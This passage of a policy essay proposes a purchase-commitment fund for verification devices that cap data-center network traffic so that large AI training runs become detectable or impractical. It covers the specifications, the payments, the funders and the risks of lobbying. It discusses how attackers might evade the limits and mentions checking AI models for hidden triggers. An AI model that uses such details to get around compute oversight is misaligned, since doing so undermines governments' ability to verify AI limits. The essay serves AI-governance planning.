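3. A pod behind it can answer users' text questions at no less than 95 percent of its normal speed.
4. Training a model across several pods takes at least 100 times as long as normal, even with the best low-communication method the committee can find.
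5. Independent attackers, with six months, $5 million and ten units to take apart, fail to get around the limit without leaving visible evidence.
6. The owner can load a new model only through a server that inspectors have checked.

The limit of 2 megabytes is enough for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a large model outputs up to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip. At two bytes per token, a pod of 64 chips needs about 1.3 megabytes a second. Images need far more. In the experiment, a single image generator produced bursts of 700 kilobytes a second, so pods that serve images would need a higher limit, which would also make cheating easier.

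The fourth requirement specifies a result and leaves the method open, so a supplier could meet it with a technology that the funder had never considered. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a competing system with a similar aim. That system would make it too expensive to train a model at least ten times larger than today's biggest.

The funder names two members of the committee, the governments most likely to sign an agreement together name two more, and those four choose the fifth. No member may work for a supplier or an AI company, or own shares in one. The committee has 60 days to rule on each device and must publish its reasons.

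The fund also has to check that data centers use the devices they buy. If a device costs $2,000 to make, the supplier earns $6,000 on each sale. It could secretly refund a friendly data center's $3,000 and still profit from devices that nobody uses. So the fund pays a top-up only after an inspector has seen the device working.

The milestones first test what is most likely to fail, which VaxGen's contract did not do. A supplier gets $5 million when its prototype restricts a small cluster while outside experts spend a month trying to get a training run past it, another $5 million when the prototype withstands physical tampering, and $10 million when 500 units have run in a working data center for three months. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also recommends starting with a demonstration in existing equipment, and warns that nobody yet knows whether manufacturers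 could produce network taps, a related device, in large enough numbers.

If a supplier receives all three payments and then fails, the fund can pay for 36,000 top-ups instead of 40,000. When the committee revises the specification, the fund covers up to $5 million of a supplier's extra costs. It pays half the top-up for a device that meets only the old version.

### What if governments never agree?

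The top-up alone would not persuade a company to start. Suppose that developing the device costs $70 million and succeeds with probability 0.6, and that the chance of an agreement within four years is 0.2. If both happen, the supplier earns $6,000 on each of 40,000 units, or $240 million. Its expected income is

0.6 × 0.2 × $240 million = $28.8 million

so it doesn't invest. A subsidy for buyers is worth little when there are probably no buyers.

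The reserve order takes over most of the political risk. If the device works but no agreement comes, the fund spends $160 million on 20,000 units, and the supplier earns $120 million. Its expected income becomes

0.6 × (0.2 × $240 million + 0.8 × $120 million) = $86.4 million

and it goes ahead. It would still just break even, at $72 million, if a rival took half the sales after an agreement. Only the first supplier to qualify gets the reserve order, since splitting it would leave neither with enough.

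The funder may end up storing devices that nobody is required to use. If governments reach an agreement later, the funder can sell them for $3,000 each, and inspection of the first 1.28 million chips can begin almost immediately. But if training methods have changed by then, the devices may be worthless. A funder should not sign this contract if it thinks that an agreement is very unlikely and that having devices ready would not make one more likely.

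### Who would pay?

CGD estimates that the AI boom could lead to between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. CGD is trying to attract some of this money, and the estimate depends on AI fortunes lasting, but the sample fund would need only a single payment equal to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of one year's estimated giving. CGD's list of commitments for donors totals between $10 billion and $12 billion. It includes vaccines, medical tests and a way to reduce methane from livestock, but nothing to secure AI systems or verify what they are doing.

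| Payer | Would suppliers trust the promise? | How quickly could it act? | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government fund like the Special Reserve Fund | Fairly well, if the money is set aside for several years | About two years, going by BioShield | Fear of slowing its own AI industry |
| Philanthropy | Yes, if donors pay in cash at the start | Months | Many donors' wealth is in AI companies |
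| AI companies jointly | Only if a trustee holds the money | Months | They would be paying for limits on themselves |
| Several states together | Yes, once they have signed | Several years | Each may want a way to cheat |

A government can require the devices as well as pay for them, but its priorities may shift within days. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) describes a planned US executive order that would have given trusted defenders up to 90 days of early access to new AI models. President Trump withdrew it in May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because of objections that it could hinder American leadership in AI. He signed a version in June with a limit of 30 days. An administration that hesitated over early access would probably be reluctant to buy devices that stop training altogether.

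A dedicated fund would at least make the money less dependent on yearly budgets. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund for the United States, with several years of funding that would increase automatically in an emergency. Such a fund would suit a contract for AI-based pathogen detection, which a government needs every year and has no reason to fear.

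Several states acting together could make the strongest promise, because they would also decide whether data centers must have the devices. But they would be slow. Donors to the pneumococcal fund pledged money in 2007, and the program opened two years later. Rival states would also have to choose a device that neither could secretly control. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes a plan for the United States and China to verify limits on AI. He argues that outside experts can supply some of the technical knowledge a government lacks, but not the ability to buy things competently, enforce rules or keep its commitments.

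AI companies have the money and the engineers, and they own or rent the data centers. They could also create some demand by installing the devices voluntarily. But companies that helped write the specification could ask for a generous traffic limit that their own researchers already knew how to evade. Delaney recommends independent judges for prizes that AI company employees fund, and this contract would need independent judges even more.

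### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is one of the richest potential donors. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its name for helping society cope with the risks of more capable AI. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, part of it toward that promise. The sample contract would take 0.8 percent of the $25 billion.

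The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. A purchase commitment would suit these well because a buyer could write a specification for any of them. The foundation's latest announcements are of grants, though. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits that are exploring how AI can help their communities (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). It is also running a $50 million program with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

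The OpenAI Foundation would be an awkward payer for devices that prevent training, because it controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*) and owns a large stake in the company (The Next Web, *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*). Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's resilience program. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September, which adds expertise but doesn't change where the foundation's wealth comes from.

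Any donor with a fortune in AI shares has a version of this problem. An agreement to stop training would probably reduce the value of the shares just when the top-ups fell due. A pledge to pay later would therefore be least reliable when suppliers most needed the money, so the sample contract requires cash at the start. The trustee also needs to protect the money from the donor's creditors. Delaney similarly proposes running prizes through an organization with very little risk of bankruptcy.

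### Somewhere to keep the money

CGD proposes a permanent institution, the "AMC bank," to run many purchase commitments. The bank would standardize contracts, arrange independent verification, hold donors' money and make the payments. The World Bank did part of this for the pneumococcal fund, and CGD thinks development banks could do it for other commitments that help poor countries. Verification devices fall outside development banks' mandate, and many other commitments are too small for each to justify its own trust fund.

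An AMC bank would help suppliers trust promises from donors they don't know, and new funds wouldn't have to write contracts from scratch. But no one has agreed to host the bank, and CGD acknowledges that building it will take time. CGD doesn't think donors should wait for it before funding commitments that are ready, so a first contract for AI defenses could use an ordinary trustee.

The best way to start seems to be with cash from donors who don't control an AI company, while the interested governments choose some of the judges. The governments would not have to spend anything until they reached an agreement, and by then they would have helped approve the device.

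### When would another kind of funding work better?

A funder could instead hire a company and pay the full $70 million for development. If it chose an equally good company, it would have the same 0.6 chance of getting a working design. Under the sample contract, the fund expects to spend about $101 million, not counting any early payments it loses, and gets an average of 14,400 finished devices for the extra money. It also doesn't have to predict which company will succeed, though that matters less if only two or three teams can do the work.

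| Method | When it works best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Nobody can yet specify a product, or the result is shared knowledge | Generating data for AI-based pathogen detection |
| Focused research organization | One full-time team has to build a large shared tool | Automatically securing important open-source code |
| Direct government development | The work needs secrets or official powers | Hunting for hidden behavior in AI models used by the military |
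| Early access for defenders | Existing AI models can already do the job | Finding and fixing flaws in a water utility's software |
| Purchase commitment | Several suppliers could make a product that the buyer can test | Verification devices, once a prototype works |

The projects in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* show push funding done well. IFP helps turn a selected proposal into a concrete plan, introduces its author to donors and looks for someone to lead the project. Donors then fund a team without knowing whether it will succeed. That makes sense for the pathogen data, because many companies could use it but no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

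Ordinary grants are often too small for such work. IFP points out that the standard US grant for medical research gives a single scientist about $600,000 over three to five years, while training a large AI model costs far more. A focused research organization avoids this limit by employing engineers and scientists together for a few years to produce one tool or dataset. Such an organization could suit the Great Refactor, an IFP project to automatically repair a common class of flaws in critical open-source code at large scale.

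Government teams are a better choice when outsiders can't see the problem. IFP wants the Defense Department to lead an effort to check AI models for hidden triggers, with some experts attacking the models and others defending them. An enemy could learn from a public specification for that work what the defenders were looking for. But the government would have to recruit people who understand AI and pay them enough to stay.

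Early access is the fastest method. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyber tools, plus training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The program starts with American utilities, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. A week earlier, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies had warned of a "narrowing window" before AI attacks put critical services at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*.

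This help will reach organizations that could never run a purchase commitment. But most of it is OpenAI's own products, so the cost to the company may be well below $1 billion. Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone becomes safer. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange complains that researchers release tools for vaccine developers without asking whether the developers want them or can fit them into their work. He wants governments to run randomized trials that measure how much AI helps expert defenders. A funder could use the same trials to decide when to pay for a tool.

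Verification devices probably need grants first and a purchase commitment later. Grants could pay several teams to build prototypes now, while the field is small and nobody has shown that the hardware can resist a determined government. Signing the sample contract would be much safer after one of the prototypes had survived an attack.

### What if the danger comes first?

A promise to pay for a defense in four years doesn't help a country that needs it next year. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that governments will need the devices. If the devices take three years to arrive, there is a 49 percent chance that governments will need them before then. If the funder takes an extra year to design the contract, the chance rises to 59 percent.

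This is a good reason to start with grants and early access, but the contract can still be useful. Funders can cut the delay by paying for prototypes while lawyers write the terms. Simple software limits could also serve as a crude substitute for the finished device, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install them with a few weeks' work. A suspicious rival shouldn't trust these limits, but a company could use them to show its own government that it had paused training.

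If the danger arrives before the defense is ready, the fund will still have most of its money, but that is little comfort after a disaster, and the donors could have spent it on something faster. A purchase commitment should therefore never be the only defense against a threat that might arrive within a year or two.

### Would suppliers lobby to keep the threat on the list?

Suppliers would have a strong reason to lobby for a requirement. Under the sample contract, a supplier with a finished device earns $240 million if governments require it and $120 million if they don't. Lobbying that raised the chance of a requirement by ten percentage points would be worth $12 million to the supplier. Emergent, the anthrax vaccine maker, spent about $3 million a year on lobbying, even though BioShield assigned threat assessment and purchasing to different departments.

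The best protection against lobbying is the fund's expiry. The fund places one reserve order and then closes, so a supplier that wants more has to persuade somebody to set up a new fund. A larger reserve order would also weaken the supplier's incentive to lobby for an agreement, because it would lose less if none came. If the fund spent the whole $200 million on 25,000 units, raising the chance of an agreement by ten percentage points would be worth $9 million to the supplier instead of $12 million, but the fund would have more devices sitting in a warehouse.

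Suppliers would also lobby over the details, for example to keep a traffic limit that only their device could meet. Publishing the committee's reasons would make this easier to notice. AI companies that want to keep training would lobby against an agreement, and they have far more money than a maker of network hardware.

### Could someone turn the defense into a weapon?

The form of the commitment and who pays for it would depend on the defense. Moulange argues that in biology, attackers start with an advantage, since a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine needs factories and nurses. A tool that helps both sides equally may therefore make things worse. His example is AI for designing proteins, which can improve a vaccine or a pathogen. Tools that trace an engineered virus back to its makers offer attackers almost no help and may deter them.

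He recommends asking how long a rival state would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it, and how long a terrorist group would need. Both questions come from Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research program. A funder could ask outside experts these questions before publishing a specification. If the answers were alarming, it could develop the defense in secret or choose a different one.

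Software repair carries a similar risk, because attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws. For this reason, the Foundation for American Innovation wants defenders to work in secure environments, and it cites reports that unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through an outside vendor. Under a contract for code repair, the buyer could pay only after a patch is available, and withhold payment from a supplier that let the flaw leak.

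A traffic limiter is harder to misuse than a network tap, which reads the traffic itself. The limiter needs to measure only how much data passes, so the data center can encrypt the contents. But anyone who secretly controlled the limiters could cut off a rival's AI systems during a crisis. For network taps, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that records a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data center. An auditor could later ask for particular pieces of the original data and check that they match the fingerprints. For either kind of device, both countries would want to take apart randomly chosen units before and after installation.
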